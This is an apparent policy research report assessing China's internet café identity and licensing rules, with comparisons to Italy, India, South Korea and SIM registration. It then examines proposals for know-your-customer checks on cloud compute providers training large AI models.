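Reports differ widely on how many cafés the spring 2001 campaign closed. By mid-June, more than 40,000 police had taken part and the authorities had closed fewer than 2,000 cafés, according to *Legal Daily* figures cited by Human Rights in China, a campaign group. Later that year, News On 6 relayed a Chinese newspaper's count of closures that was nine times as high, and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2001* gives a similar figure. The closures may have continued after the three-month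 campaign ended, or the later count may include temporary closures.

After the 2002 fire, Beijing shut every café in the city. Other places did the same, but most soon let their cafés reopen, according to the Associated Press' *China Imposes New Web Cafe Rules*. A national safety check followed, and most of its closures were also temporary, based on the figures in IT World Canada's *China shutters one in three Internet cafes*.

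Nine central bodies organised the next big campaign, which ran from February to August 2004. The State Council suspended all new approvals when it began. Xinhua's *China shuts down 8,600 illegal Internet cafes* (2004) gave an interim count in May, and *Xinhua Reports Chinese Authorities Sanctioned or Closed Over 70,000 Internet Cafes in 2004* (2005), from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, has totals up to December. That autumn eight ministries also targeted businesses near schools. Xinhua's *China shuts down 10,000 Internet bars in 2004* (2005) reports that they closed 131,481 snack counters as well as the cafés. The main figure for later years comes from a Ministry of Culture market report, which Xinhua's *China shuts down 130,000 unlicensed Internet cafes* (2011) summarised.

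| Period | Inspected | Suspended or cut off | Closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to mid-June 2001 | More than 56,800 | 6,071 | 1,943 | Human Rights in China |
| From April 2001, later count | Not given | Not given | 17,488 | News On 6 |
| Second half of 2002 | About 45,000 | Almost 12,000 | More than 3,300 | IT World Canada |
| February to early May 2004 | Not given | Not given | More than 8,600, all unlicensed | Xinhua |
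| February to August 2004 | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 1,600 | CECC |
| February to December 2004 | Not given | 21,000 "sanctioned" | 47,000, plus 2,131 licences revoked | CECC |
| October to December 2004, near schools | Not given | Not given | 12,575 | Xinhua |
| Six years to the end of 2010 | Not given | Nearly 7,000 in 2010 alone | More than 130,000, all unlicensed | Xinhua |

Adding these numbers would count many cafés twice. The 8,600 closures of early 2004 are presumably part of the 47,000 for the whole year, and the 12,575 near schools may be as well. In early 2011 the Deccan Herald quoted an official of the business registration authority as saying that more than 100,000 unlicensed cafés had been closed in five years. Most of those cafés are probably also among the ministry's 130,000.

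The 1.8 million inspections must be visits, because China had only about 110,000 cafés. That is an average of about 16 visits per café in seven months, and one visit in a hundred led to a suspension. The 1,600 permanent closures in the same row are hard to reconcile with the 8,600 that the minister of culture had announced by May, unless the 1,600 includes only licensed cafés.

Not all closures were permanent. CIO's *China closes 130,000 Internet cafes as it seeks more control* points out that the ministry's report does not include how many of the 130,000 later reopened. Officials clearly expected some closed cafés to reopen, because the Ministry of Culture and eight other bodies told inspectors in their *Notice Concerning Further Deepening Internet Cafe Management Work* (2005) to go back to unlicensed cafés they had already shut. The amounts confiscated were sometimes small. Xinhua reports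 that the authorities confiscated 391,000 yuan from illegal cafés, apparently in 2010. If the year is right, that is about 56 yuan for each of the nearly 7,000 cafés they acted against that year.

The closures reduced the number of unlicensed cafés, but the legal trade grew. Official counts rose from about 113,000 cafés in 2007 to 144,000 in 2010. Qiu (2013), in *Cybercafés in China*, calls 2004 to 2008 a period of new growth, although it began with the largest closure campaign.

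Under the 2005 notice, licensed owners had more reason to worry about admitting minors than about gaps in their customer registers. A café that admitted minors twice, or three at once, had to close for at least 15 days. It lost its permit if it admitted minors a third time, let in eight at once, or let in any outside legal opening hours. The notice also ordered officials to pursue cafés that skipped or falsified customer registration, but it didn't specify how many violations would lead to closure or the loss of a permit.

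### Why small cafés lost out

In June 2003 the Ministry of Culture allowed ten companies, most of them state-owned or part of state-owned groups, to build national café chains. From then on, culture departments were to accept applications only from chains, not individuals, according to China Daily's *Groups gain licences for Internet chains* (2003). Each of the ten had to open at least 20 cafés across two or more provinces, and every province could approve three chains of its own. One of the ten, the phone company China Unicom, had already bought 5,000 computers for 50 cafés in Anhui province.

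Chains suited the regulators because a company with 300 cafés can install the same registration software in all of them and has far more to lose than a family with one. Yu Yi, an analyst quoted by CIO, said that chains gave the government more control, and Global Voices' *China* explains the policy on chains as a way to make real-name registration easier. Some cities went further than the ministry. In December 2005, Shenzhen banned individuals from running cafés and required companies to have registered capital of 10 million yuan and at least ten outlets of their own, according to the Japanese survey of China's café laws.

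The size rules shut out small cafés more directly. Until 2014, a new café generally needed at least 100 computers and 100 square metres of floor, according to Niko Partners' *New i-Cafe and Internet Policies in China*, and some places required at least 200 computers. The 2005 notice let provinces set their own minimums and required them to produce plans for the number and location of cafés by July of that year.

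The authorities often stopped issuing new café permits. They did so during the campaigns of 2001 and 2004, and CECC's *Chinese Authorities Consider Loosening Some Restrictions on Internet Cafes* (2004) quotes officials as saying that "in principle" no new cafés would open. In 2007, fourteen departments ordered another halt, CTV News (2007) reported. Owners with preliminary approval had until 30 June to finish their preparations, and officials who approved anyone else faced discipline.

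A small café that already had its permit could carry on, but it had fewer customers over whom to spread the costs of compliance. Suppose that a security manager, registration software and the paperwork cost 40,000 yuan a year whatever the size of the café, and that each seat sells 2,000 hours a year at 2 yuan an hour. The cost per hour sold is then:

Cost per hour = fixed annual cost ÷ (seats × hours sold per seat)

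| | 20 seats | 200 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Annual takings | 80,000 yuan | 800,000 yuan |
| Fixed cost per seat | 2,000 yuan | 200 yuan |
| Fixed cost per hour sold | 1 yuan | 0.1 yuan |
| Share of takings | 50 percent | 5 percent |

The 40,000 yuan figure is invented, but takings of 4,000 yuan a seat are realistic, because the ministry's figures for 2012 imply an average of about 4,500. A bigger café needs more staff to watch the room, so its costs would rise. Even if they doubled, it would pay 0.2 yuan an hour, a fifth of what the small café pays.

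A small café owner can charge 3 yuan and lose customers to a nearby chain, or accept a buyout, which the 2005 notice encouraged chains to offer. Adding seats requires official permission and more capital. The remaining option is to stop complying, which saves a 20-seat café ten times as much per hour sold as a 200-seat one. InternetNews' *China Shutters 3,300 Cybercafes* reports that unlicensed cafés also kept their prices down by saving on tax. A small compute provider would face the same incentives if KYC costs were largely fixed.

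### Rented permits and hidden cafés

GigaLaw's *China to Stop Licensing New Internet Cafes* (2007) reports that the inspection accompanying the 2007 halt looked for cafés that rented out their licences and cafés that failed to register customers. This is evidence that regulators suspected a trade in licences, but it doesn't show how large the trade was. The 2005 notice also tells officials to end "false chain phenomena", which presumably refers to independent cafés that put up a chain's sign to get its permit but were still run by the same owner.

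Either arrangement weakens the threat of revocation, because the five-year ban applies to the person named on the permit, and whoever actually ran the business can rent another permit.

Many owners operated without a licence. In the summer of 2007 inspectors in Guangzhou found more than 2,000 unlicensed cafés in a city with 980 licensed ones, according to the Japanese survey. Niko Partners estimated, probably in the later 2000s, that China had 185,000 cafés, including 71,000 without a licence, according to the trade site Game Developer. That leaves 114,000 licensed cafés, almost exactly the official count for 2007, so the official figures of that period probably left out unlicensed cafés. The apparent fall from 200,000 cafés in 2002 to 110,000 a year later may therefore be mostly a change in what was counted, since none of the campaigns in between closed anywhere near 90,000 cafés.

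Some unlicensed cafés posed as computer schools, job-training classes, reading rooms or "e-sports clubs", according to the notices of 2004, 2005 and 2007. In the countryside some operated in private houses, where inspectors could hardly monitor them, and Pew Research Center suggests that the 2007 halt may have limited only the official cafés. Hiding could also be dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor describes illegal cafés in Beijing with blocked-up windows and a single exit, to make the police less likely to notice them. Enforcement meant to make cafés safer may also have helped trap customers in the 2002 fire, since witnesses told IPS that the manager might have locked the only door to avoid a police check.

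Migrant workers and other poor customers depended on unlicensed cafés most. A poor district or small township often could not support a café with 100 or 200 machines, so its only café was likely to be illegal. The authorities concentrated some of their crackdowns on those areas.

Local governments had reasons to be lenient. Cafés brought in rent, wages and some tax, while Beijing expected local governments to pay for inspections. In May 2004 the minister of culture, Sun Jiazheng, complained that some local governments did not punish cafés severely for admitting minors. The 2005 notice calls for an end to "local protection", and the 2007 notice threatens to punish officials who take bribes, collect illegal fees, invest in cafés or shield unlicensed ones. Decree 363 had banned most of these practices five years earlier, which suggests that some officials were not complying.

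Chains had 40 percent of the country's cafés at the end of 2012, up from nearly 30 percent two years before, according to a Ministry of Culture annual report cited in Marbridge Consulting's *China's 2012 Internet Café Market Down 13% YoY* (2013). But the ministry acknowledged in the same report that a large number of unlicensed cafés remained in business, after more than a decade of closures and inspections. For the first premise of the argument from precedent, this means that enforcement reached only part of the market at best.

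### The rules loosen

The government eventually reached a similar view. In 2013 it dropped the requirement that new cafés belong to a chain, and in 2014 it removed the cap on the total number of cafés and the 100-computer minimum. A café then needed only 20 square metres of floor, with two square metres for each computer, so it could legally operate with ten machines or fewer.

Han Xianfeng, an official in the culture ministry, said the strict limits had led to the spread of illegal cafés, according to the South China Morning Post's *China eases restrictions on number of internet cafes but adds space requirements*. Han thought the larger cities had enough cafés but their outskirts, small towns and rural areas did not. A ministry has little to gain by blaming its own policy, so his statement is stronger evidence than usual that the cap had side effects. The identity check and usage log requirements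 stayed in force throughout. The government seems to have decided that it could keep the duties it cared about without limiting the number of cafés.

### Phones, broadband and the pandemic

The café trade did shrink in these years, and it is tempting to credit (or blame) the rules. The market figures make that difficult.

| Year | Cafés | Users | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Not given | About 135 million | 88.6 billion yuan | CIO, Global Voices |
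| 2010 | 144,000 | 163 million | 77.1 billion yuan | CIO, Global Voices |
| 2012 | 136,000 | 126 million | 53.7 billion yuan | Marbridge Consulting |
| 2014 | About 140,000 | 117 million | 57 billion yuan | Shanghai Daily |

Café revenue fell in 2010, which Global Voices attributes to the squeeze on small cafés. But the number of café users rose by 21 percent that year, so people were still going to cafés and spending less on average. After nine years of inspections, closures and identity checks, cafés served about 36 percent of China's internet users in 2010, up from 20.5 percent at the end of 2000, before the first campaign.

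The later decline looks much more like the effect of technology. By 2012 the share of internet users who went online at cafés had dropped to 22 percent, while the share who went online by phone rose from 66 to 76 percent, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. The number of cafés fell that year for the first time in eight years. Xinhua's *China sees Internet bars contraction* (2013) reports that the ministry attributed the fall to home broadband, mobile internet and rising operating costs. The rules may have caused some of those costs, but nobody seems to have separated compliance costs from rent and wages.

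The kind of customer who left fits this explanation. *Cybercafes in Decline* (Lan, 2013) describes a survey of 8,581 café users which found that the proportion of women was falling, because those who mainly wanted to chat could now do it on a phone. Many of the customers who stayed had a computer at home and came to play games with friends. *Cybercafes losing business to smartphones* (An and Qi, 2014) describes a café owner who installed a coffee machine to attract customers. The machine was popular but did not reverse the decline.

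The rules probably affected which cafés survived. In 2012 the number of cafés fell by 6.9 percent while the number of computers in them rose by 3.7 percent, so the average café grew from about 79 computers to 88. Chain policy and fixed costs would both raise the average, but so would gamers' preference for large rooms with new screens, and these causes overlap too much to separate.

Revenue recovered in 2014 after four years of decline, according to Shanghai Daily's *China to rate Internet cafes for better service*. The looser rules may have helped. But there were fewer users than in 2012, and each spent more, which suggests that cafés were turning into gaming venues.

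Pandemic health orders, unrelated to licences or identity checks, then closed cafés across China in early 2020, and some presumably never reopened. There are probably fewer cafés now than the 140,000 of the mid-2010s, though how many fewer is unclear. Some still operate without a licence, and inspectors in Xiamen found unlicensed cafés in 2024.

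## What identity rules achieved in China and elsewhere

Phones and home broadband explain most of the cafés' decline, so whether the first premise is true depends on what happened in the cafés that stayed open, and on which aim of the rules is being judged. The Chinese government had at least four aims: to prevent fires, keep minors out, catch criminals, and suppress banned content, including political content.

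The fire safety rules succeeded if fewer people died in café fires after 2002. A count of café fires before and after that year could show this, but nobody seems to have published one. The ban on barred windows and locked exits was sensible, though it only protected customers of cafés that inspectors could find. Fire safety also has little to do with identity, so it is the least useful of the four aims as a guide to regulating compute.

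### Keeping minors out

The evidence is best for the aim of keeping minors out of cafés, because CNNIC, the official body that surveys internet use in China, asked young people where they went online. CNNIC's *2009年中国青少年上网行为调查报告* (2010) reports that 37.6 percent of internet users under 18 still used cafés in 2009, seven years after Decree 363 banned minors from them. That was about 30 million of the 79 million internet users of that age. In the countryside the share was 46.2 percent. Some of those surveyed presumably denied going, so the true figures may be higher.

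The share then fell. CNNIC's *2012年中国青少年上网行为调查报告* (2013) attributes the drop to government supervision of cafés, but also describes the remaining 25.9 percent as high and calls for stricter checks. University students provide a rough test of this explanation because nearly all of them are adults, to whom the ban did not apply.

| Share of internet users who used cafés | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | Relative fall, 2009–2012 |
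|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 37.6% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 31% |
| University students | 54.7% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 39% |

If the ban had driven the decline, minors should have left faster than university students, but they left more slowly. The comparison is imperfect because university students probably found it easier to get a laptop, and the ban may partly explain why the share of minors was lower at the start (as may parents and a lack of pocket money). Still, these figures give little support to the idea that inspectors caused the fall.

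Later figures are more favourable to the rules. CNNIC's *2015年中国青少年上网行为研究报告* (2016) found that café use among minors fell from 17.7 to 10.6 percent in a single year, though that still left about 14 million minors using cafés. Among all users under 25 it hardly changed, going from 24.4 to 24.2 percent. Young adults must therefore have gone to cafés more while minors went less, which is what one would expect if the ban had started to work. Card readers may have made it harder for cafés to admit minors. But the cafés' turn towards gaming could also have priced out teenagers, regardless of the ban. The survey covered only going online by computer, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

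For *Of Young People and Internet Cafés*, Xiao and Higgins (2021) surveyed 698 high-school students, with an average age of 17.4, at three schools in Shenzhen, rural Hunan and Tibet, and interviewed at least 15 at each school. Students at all three went to internet cafés, which were easy to find nearby. The schools banned visits on weekdays, and two threatened to expel students who went. One boy in Hunan described slipping out to a café at lunchtime, getting caught by his teachers and having to write an apology. Nothing in his account suggests that the café tried to stop him.

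Xiao and Higgins also tested whether café visits were associated with poor schoolwork, as many parents and teachers believed. Students who had never been to a café were less likely to report doing badly, but this difference disappeared when they compared students from similar backgrounds. This suggests that even a perfectly enforced ban might have done less for children's education than its supporters expected. It is far from proof that cafés were harmless, because the students reported their own performance and the three schools were not a random sample.

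Café owners had to enforce the ban against their own customers. In *Internet Policy in China*, a field study of cafés, Sun (2010) describes small owners as both regulators and regulated, and says they and their customers kept trying to evade state enforcement.

### Tracing a crime and preventing one

An identity rule can help police trace the person behind a known act, such as a threat posted on a website. It can also prevent crime, perhaps because would-be offenders expect to be caught. To show that the café rules helped with tracing, a researcher would want to know how many police inquiries at cafés led to the right person. Showing that the rules prevented crime would require evidence of fewer offences overall, not just in cafés, because offenders could have gone elsewhere.

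Neither figure seems to be public for China. Police have announced arrests of wanted people who registered at a café with their own identity cards, but these are official claims that never cover cases where the register was blank or wrong, so they do not show how often the system worked.

Such arrests also depend on checking every customer against a list of wanted people, which is different from tracing and requires a live feed from the cafés. Beijing set up a system that could provide one. CECC's *Beijing Requires Photo Registration at All Internet Cafes by December* (2008) reports that every café in the city had to install a machine that photographed first-time customers, scanned their identity cards and forwarded the results to a law-enforcement department.

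For tracing, several things have to go right in succession. Suppose that clerks register 80 percent of customers, that 90 percent of those customers use their own card, and that the police ask for the record in time in 90 percent of cases. If these are independent, the chance of finding the right person is:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

These numbers are invented, but real averages would also be a poor guide to offenders, who are not average customers. Someone planning a fraud can look for a café that skips the check or bring a cousin's card, so their chance of being traced may be close to zero even if the average is high. Someone who loses their temper and posts a threat from their usual seat is much easier to find. Café records should therefore be most useful against people who did not plan to commit a crime, or did not know they were committing one.

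The authorities tried to stop customers using borrowed identity cards. In 2010 cafés in Sichuan province began to require customers to swipe a chip-based identity card, and an employee in Chengdu told Radio Free Asia (*China Expands Internet Controls*) that the card had to be the customer's own. In an earlier campaign in Wuhan, police had detained people who used their relatives' cards. Decree 363 penalises the café, so detaining customers went further than the decree. It is unknown whether the detentions reduced borrowing.

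### Political control

By the government's standard, the rules would succeed if people in cafés stopped reading and posting what it had banned. The evidence on whether they did is mostly testimony. Tibetans in Lhasa told the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, that security officers sometimes detained people for long interrogations on suspicion of visiting banned websites or reading emails from India. One expected the authorities to use new registration cards mainly to monitor what Tibetans told one another. The group also reports that café users used proxy sites to get around the blocks, and that the authorities then blocked those sites too.

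The rules may well have deterred people from visiting banned sites more than they deterred ordinary crime. A person who hears about one interrogation can decide never to open a banned site again, so the police can frighten many people by tracing a few. But Sun describes many café customers as interested in email and entertainment and not much in politics, which would have left less to deter. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. A government that wanted silence would consider this deterrence a success, though others would consider it the main harm of the rules.

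### Italy and India

Italy introduced a similar package after the London bombings of July 2005. The cabinet approved a decree named after the interior minister, Giuseppe Pisanu, on 22 July, and its measures took effect on 1 August. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, Pisanu denied that they were exceptional. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* reports that businesses needed a police licence to offer public Wi-Fi, and had to see each user's identity document and keep records of use. Italy, a democracy, therefore used three of China's four instruments, though for a different reason.

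Italy's decree required cafés to copy the passport details of everyone who used a computer, telephone or fax machine, and one owner in Rome said he had lost about 10 percent of his business and paid $1,600 for monitoring equipment, according to United Press International's *Italy now tracks Internet cafe use* (2005). Freedom House says many observers blamed the decree for the slow spread of Wi-Fi in Italy.

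There is much less evidence on whether the rules helped against terrorism. Paolo Gentiloni, an opposition politician who wanted to repeal Italy's rules, wrote in Blitz Quotidiano after five years that they had been of no particular use against it. This is an opponent's claim rather than a study's finding, but the government offered little in reply. It renewed the rules every year and then let them lapse in 2011. *Italy to liberalise wifi access from 2011* (2010) reports that Roberto Maroni, by then interior minister, said technology had overtaken the restrictions. He may have been thinking of mobile internet. EDRi's *Italy decrees data retention until 31 December 2007* reports that the 2005 decree also made phone companies identify customers before activating a mobile service, so someone who went online by phone was already on a register.

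India adopted the Information Technology (Guidelines for Cyber Cafe) Rules in April 2011. Cafés had to register with a government agency, check every user's identity document, and keep a log of users and the websites they visited for at least a year. They also had to report the log to the authorities every month. On paper, these retention and reporting requirements are stricter than those in Decree 363. India does not appear to have repealed the rules, and no evaluation of their effect on crime seems to exist.

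### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea's rule covered websites rather than cafés, but it produced much better data. After several cases around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed and abused individuals, a law of January 2007 required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could still appear under a nickname. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of the judgment that ended the rule, sites had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down. Sites could therefore have to keep the record indefinitely if nobody removed the post.

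The law at first covered portals with 300,000 users a day and news sites with 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. A site that disobeyed an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $30,000.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, measured abusive language on a political forum where people used nicknames and on a newspaper's forum where people already posted under their real names. They counted the posts that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect in July 2007, and did the same for the same period a year earlier.

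| Share of posts with swear words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, the share fell by more than a quarter after the law, whereas it had risen in the same weeks of 2006. This is probably the best evidence anywhere that an identity rule changed how people behaved. But there is reason for caution. The last row of the table shows that the share on the real-name forum fell by 1.7 percentage points in 2006 without any law, more than the 1.45-point fall on the nickname forum in 2007, so swings of this size evidently happen for other reasons.

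The results for individual users are also less encouraging. Of 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 32 percent swore again in the month after it, compared with 30 percent in the 2006 comparison group. The people who had been swearing therefore behaved much as before, and the forum may have become politer mainly because the mix of people posting changed. Cho and Kim are inconsistent about who improved. In their abstract they credit frequent posters, but in their individual-level analysis they find that frequent posters swore more after the law and occasional posters swore less.

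Over six months, the share of posts with swear words fell further, to 3.26 percent. But the period included a presidential election and the forum became much busier, so the average number of such posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month. The number presumably matters more than the share to the people those posts target.

It is also unclear why the law would have affected existing users. Most large Korean sites already verified people's identities when they signed up, so the law did not make these users any easier to trace. If it changed their behaviour, it probably did so by reminding them that they could be identified.

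The regulator's own research found an even smaller effect. Poynter (2012), citing a TechCrunch article, reports that malicious comments fell by 0.9 percent. It is unclear whether this means 0.9 percentage points, which would be fairly close to the fall on the nickname forum, or 0.9 percent of the original number, which would be almost no change.

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular South Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld. The following month the government said it would scrap the real-name rule, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the rule made the breach worse. The argument has some merit, because hackers can't steal records that a site doesn't hold. But many sites had collected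 identities before the law required it, so they might have held much of this information anyway.

The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the real-name rule on 23 August 2012, on grounds of free expression and control over personal data. In its reasoning, the court also found no evidence that abusive posts had fallen significantly, and noted that users could move to foreign sites or to social networks, which the rule did not cover. In January 2021 it struck down a separate real-name rule for election periods (*Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021).

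The court also argued that police could usually trace a poster through the IP address without any identity rule. It conceded that this might fail when someone used another person's computer, but thought a borrowed name would defeat the identity check just as easily. The argument is convincing for people posting from home but much weaker for cafés, where many strangers share a connection. The café rules may therefore be more useful to police than the Korean experience suggests.

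### SIM cards

Many countries also require people to register when they buy a prepaid SIM card, usually to reduce crime. The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, reviewed the evidence in *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) and found no empirical proof that registration does so. The GSMA isn't neutral, because operators pay for much of the registration, but governments that wanted to prove it wrong could have published their figures.

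Mexico is the usual example of failure. It required mobile phone users to register from 2009 and dropped the requirement in 2012, after reported extortion calls and kidnappings had increased. Violence was rising for other reasons, however, and might have risen faster without registration, so the increase does not show that registration was useless.

### Why a fall in café crime would prove little

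The number of café users in China fell by 28 percent between 2010 and 2014. If each user had remained as likely to commit an offence as before, the number of offences committed from cafés would also have fallen by 28 percent. Had the Chinese police published a figure showing that fall, an official could have credited the identity checks, even though the fall came only from there being fewer users.

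Dividing café crimes by the number of café users would help, but not enough, because people who came to chat switched to their phones sooner than gamers did. If chatters were more likely to send threats or run scams, their departure would lower the rate per user too. The café figures also fall when a fraudster starts working from home with a borrowed phone number, even though the fraud continues.

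China introduced its electronic checks at different times in different places, which would have allowed a better test of whether they prevented crime. Beijing introduced its machines at the end of 2008, and Sichuan introduced its card readers in the summer of 2010. A researcher with police data could have compared offences in cities that had the equipment with offences in similar cities that did not yet have it, counting those committed from homes and phones as well as from cafés. It would be decent evidence of prevention if crime fell first where the equipment was introduced first and did not rise elsewhere in the same city. Nobody seems to have done this, and the police may never have released the data.

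The first premise therefore holds only in a narrow form. The café rules did not keep minors out during their first ten years, and there is no good evidence that they reduced crime. They could give the police a name they would not otherwise have had, provided that the café was licensed, the clerk did the check and the customer used their own card. This plausibly happened often, because most customers had no reason to hide, but it is unknown how often it led to someone the police were looking for.

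## Identifying the customers of cloud providers: proposals from 2021 to 2024

The café registers were probably most useful for tracing people, and the US government first took an interest in cloud providers' customers for the same reason. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules making providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), rented American servers, used them to spy or steal data, and quickly moved to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities, so a court order served on the American company might not produce a name.

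The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had still not proposed a rule when the discussion turned to AI. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and the US government had no formal way to see who was doing so. Egan and Heim wrote their 2023 paper partly in response to this gap. Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested KYC for compute, but Egan and Heim were the first to make a detailed case for it.

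### A threshold in chip-hours

Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt most cloud customers. It would apply only above a threshold of total computing operations, initially set near the number used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers could apply the threshold using their billing records, without looking at customers' data.

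For illustration, take a threshold of 10^25 operations and chips that can do 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent utilisation:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

A customer with 4,000 such chips would reach the threshold on day 73. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent, which would come on days 37 and 58. If the provider had not completed the checks by day 73, it would have to cut off access. But the provider may not know the chips' utilisation. If it assumed they always ran at full speed, the threshold would be only 2.8 million chip-hours, and the customer would reach it on day 29. The rule would therefore have to specify what utilisation to assume.

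Egan and Heim expect few customers to approach the threshold gradually, because frontier models cost so much more to train than other models that most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

The government would also have to keep changing the threshold. Training compute was doubling every six to twelve months when Egan and Heim wrote. At that rate, a threshold fixed in late 2023 would be 8 to 64 times too low to single out the largest models three years later. But as algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous model may need less compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold more slowly.

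Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of the company's incorporation, its tax number and the names of its directors. For each beneficial owner it would need a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would check these details against official registers, ask roughly what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to. Later it would watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as apparent training by a customer who claimed to be running a finished model. It would keep records of the customers it accepted and refused.

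Providers would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order providers to suspend any customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim's examples of high risk include companies on the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods), companies whose funding is unclear, and anyone who asks for far more compute than the leading models use. Customers with strong links to a "country of concern" would also count. Some of the evidence they suggest for such links seems weak, because many ordinary companies would have a manager affiliated with a research institution in China or send a lot of data there.

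### Cloud controls or chip bans

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have gone further by stopping companies from supporting the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on cloud access and thought that controlling rented compute had advantages over controlling chip exports.

Egan and Heim argued mainly that a government can keep control over rented chips but not over exported ones. A few exported chips may be harmless, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster. With rented chips, the government can allow small uses, restrict large ones, and change the limits as the risks change. Egan and Heim also feared that a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers would send them to providers elsewhere and encourage China to concentrate on its own chips. American companies would then lose business, and the US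 government would no longer be able to see what those customers were doing.

The first argument is fairly convincing while a training run is still in progress. It is much weaker once the customer has finished training and downloaded the model, because closing the account does not take the model back, so early warnings matter. As for the second argument, China was already trying to develop its own chips, so it is hard to say how much difference a cloud ban would have made.

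### What banking teaches

Egan and Heim draw several lessons from the history of KYC in banking. The first is that regulators should impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations from the start, because years of non-compliance preceded the Bank of Boston penalty. Egan and Heim also suggest paying employees who report violations, as US law does for money laundering.

Compute customers could also split their orders to stay below the threshold, as bank customers did with transactions. If the customer with 4,000 chips divided the work equally among three providers, each would see only a third of the threshold and none would issue even the first warning. Developers prefer to train on one large, closely connected cluster, but a customer with something to hide might accept a split one.

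Providers could address this problem by comparing their customer lists, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what is allowed. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

Shell companies are another problem that compute providers would share with banks. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. The US Treasury exempted American companies from the register in March 2025, so it is now much less useful for finding out who owns or controls a US shell company.

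Banking also has an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short. Egan and Heim want something similar for compute, because customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. Such a wide range suggests that little was known about where this training could take place.

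US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect compute KYC to be far cheaper because it would affect only a few large customers and providers. That seems right as long as the threshold stays high.

### What the scheme would miss

In an appendix, Egan and Heim admit that a provider cannot always know in advance how much compute a customer will use, or see what the customer is doing with it. They hope that the network connections between chips, or traffic patterns, will help providers tell training a model from running one, but leave this to later research.

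Total compute is also only a rough guide to a model's size, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developers use two to four times the compute of that run in total. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer could therefore trigger the checks with a model whose final run took only a quarter to a half of that.

The scheme would also miss smaller models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some of these already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but that a threshold low enough to include them would produce more information than anyone could use. Their paper does not cover compute used to run finished models. A company that trains models in its own data centre would also fall outside the scheme, because it is not a cloud provider's customer, though Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme could later require such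 companies to keep the same records.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

Egan and Heim suggested building on Order 13984, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for the largest. President Biden moved partway toward this with Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. He directed the Commerce Department to require reports when foreign customers train large AI models, and to make American providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers. On 29 January 2024 the department published a proposal to carry out both orders.

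The proposed text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces in full, applies to any "U.S. person" that offers IaaS. It sets no minimum size for the provider or the order, and it covers free trials. American resellers have the same duties as other providers, but may adopt the identification programme of the company whose services they resell. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a foreign subsidiary of an American company does not count as a provider. Such a subsidiary would presumably count as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's services.

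A provider would have to take these steps with each new customer:

1. **Sort.** The provider finds out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account.
2. **Collect.** From foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider obtains a name, an address, the place from which they will use the service, payment details, an email address and a phone number. It also records the network addresses from which they manage the account, with dates and times.
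3. **Verify.** The provider checks identities before opening the account, through documents, other methods or both. It chooses the methods, but must end up with a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.
4. **Deal with failures.** The provider needs written procedures for refusing a customer it cannot identify, restricting or monitoring the account while it keeps trying, and closing the account if it fails.
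5. **Keep records.** The provider keeps the identity details, and a description of how it verified them, for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

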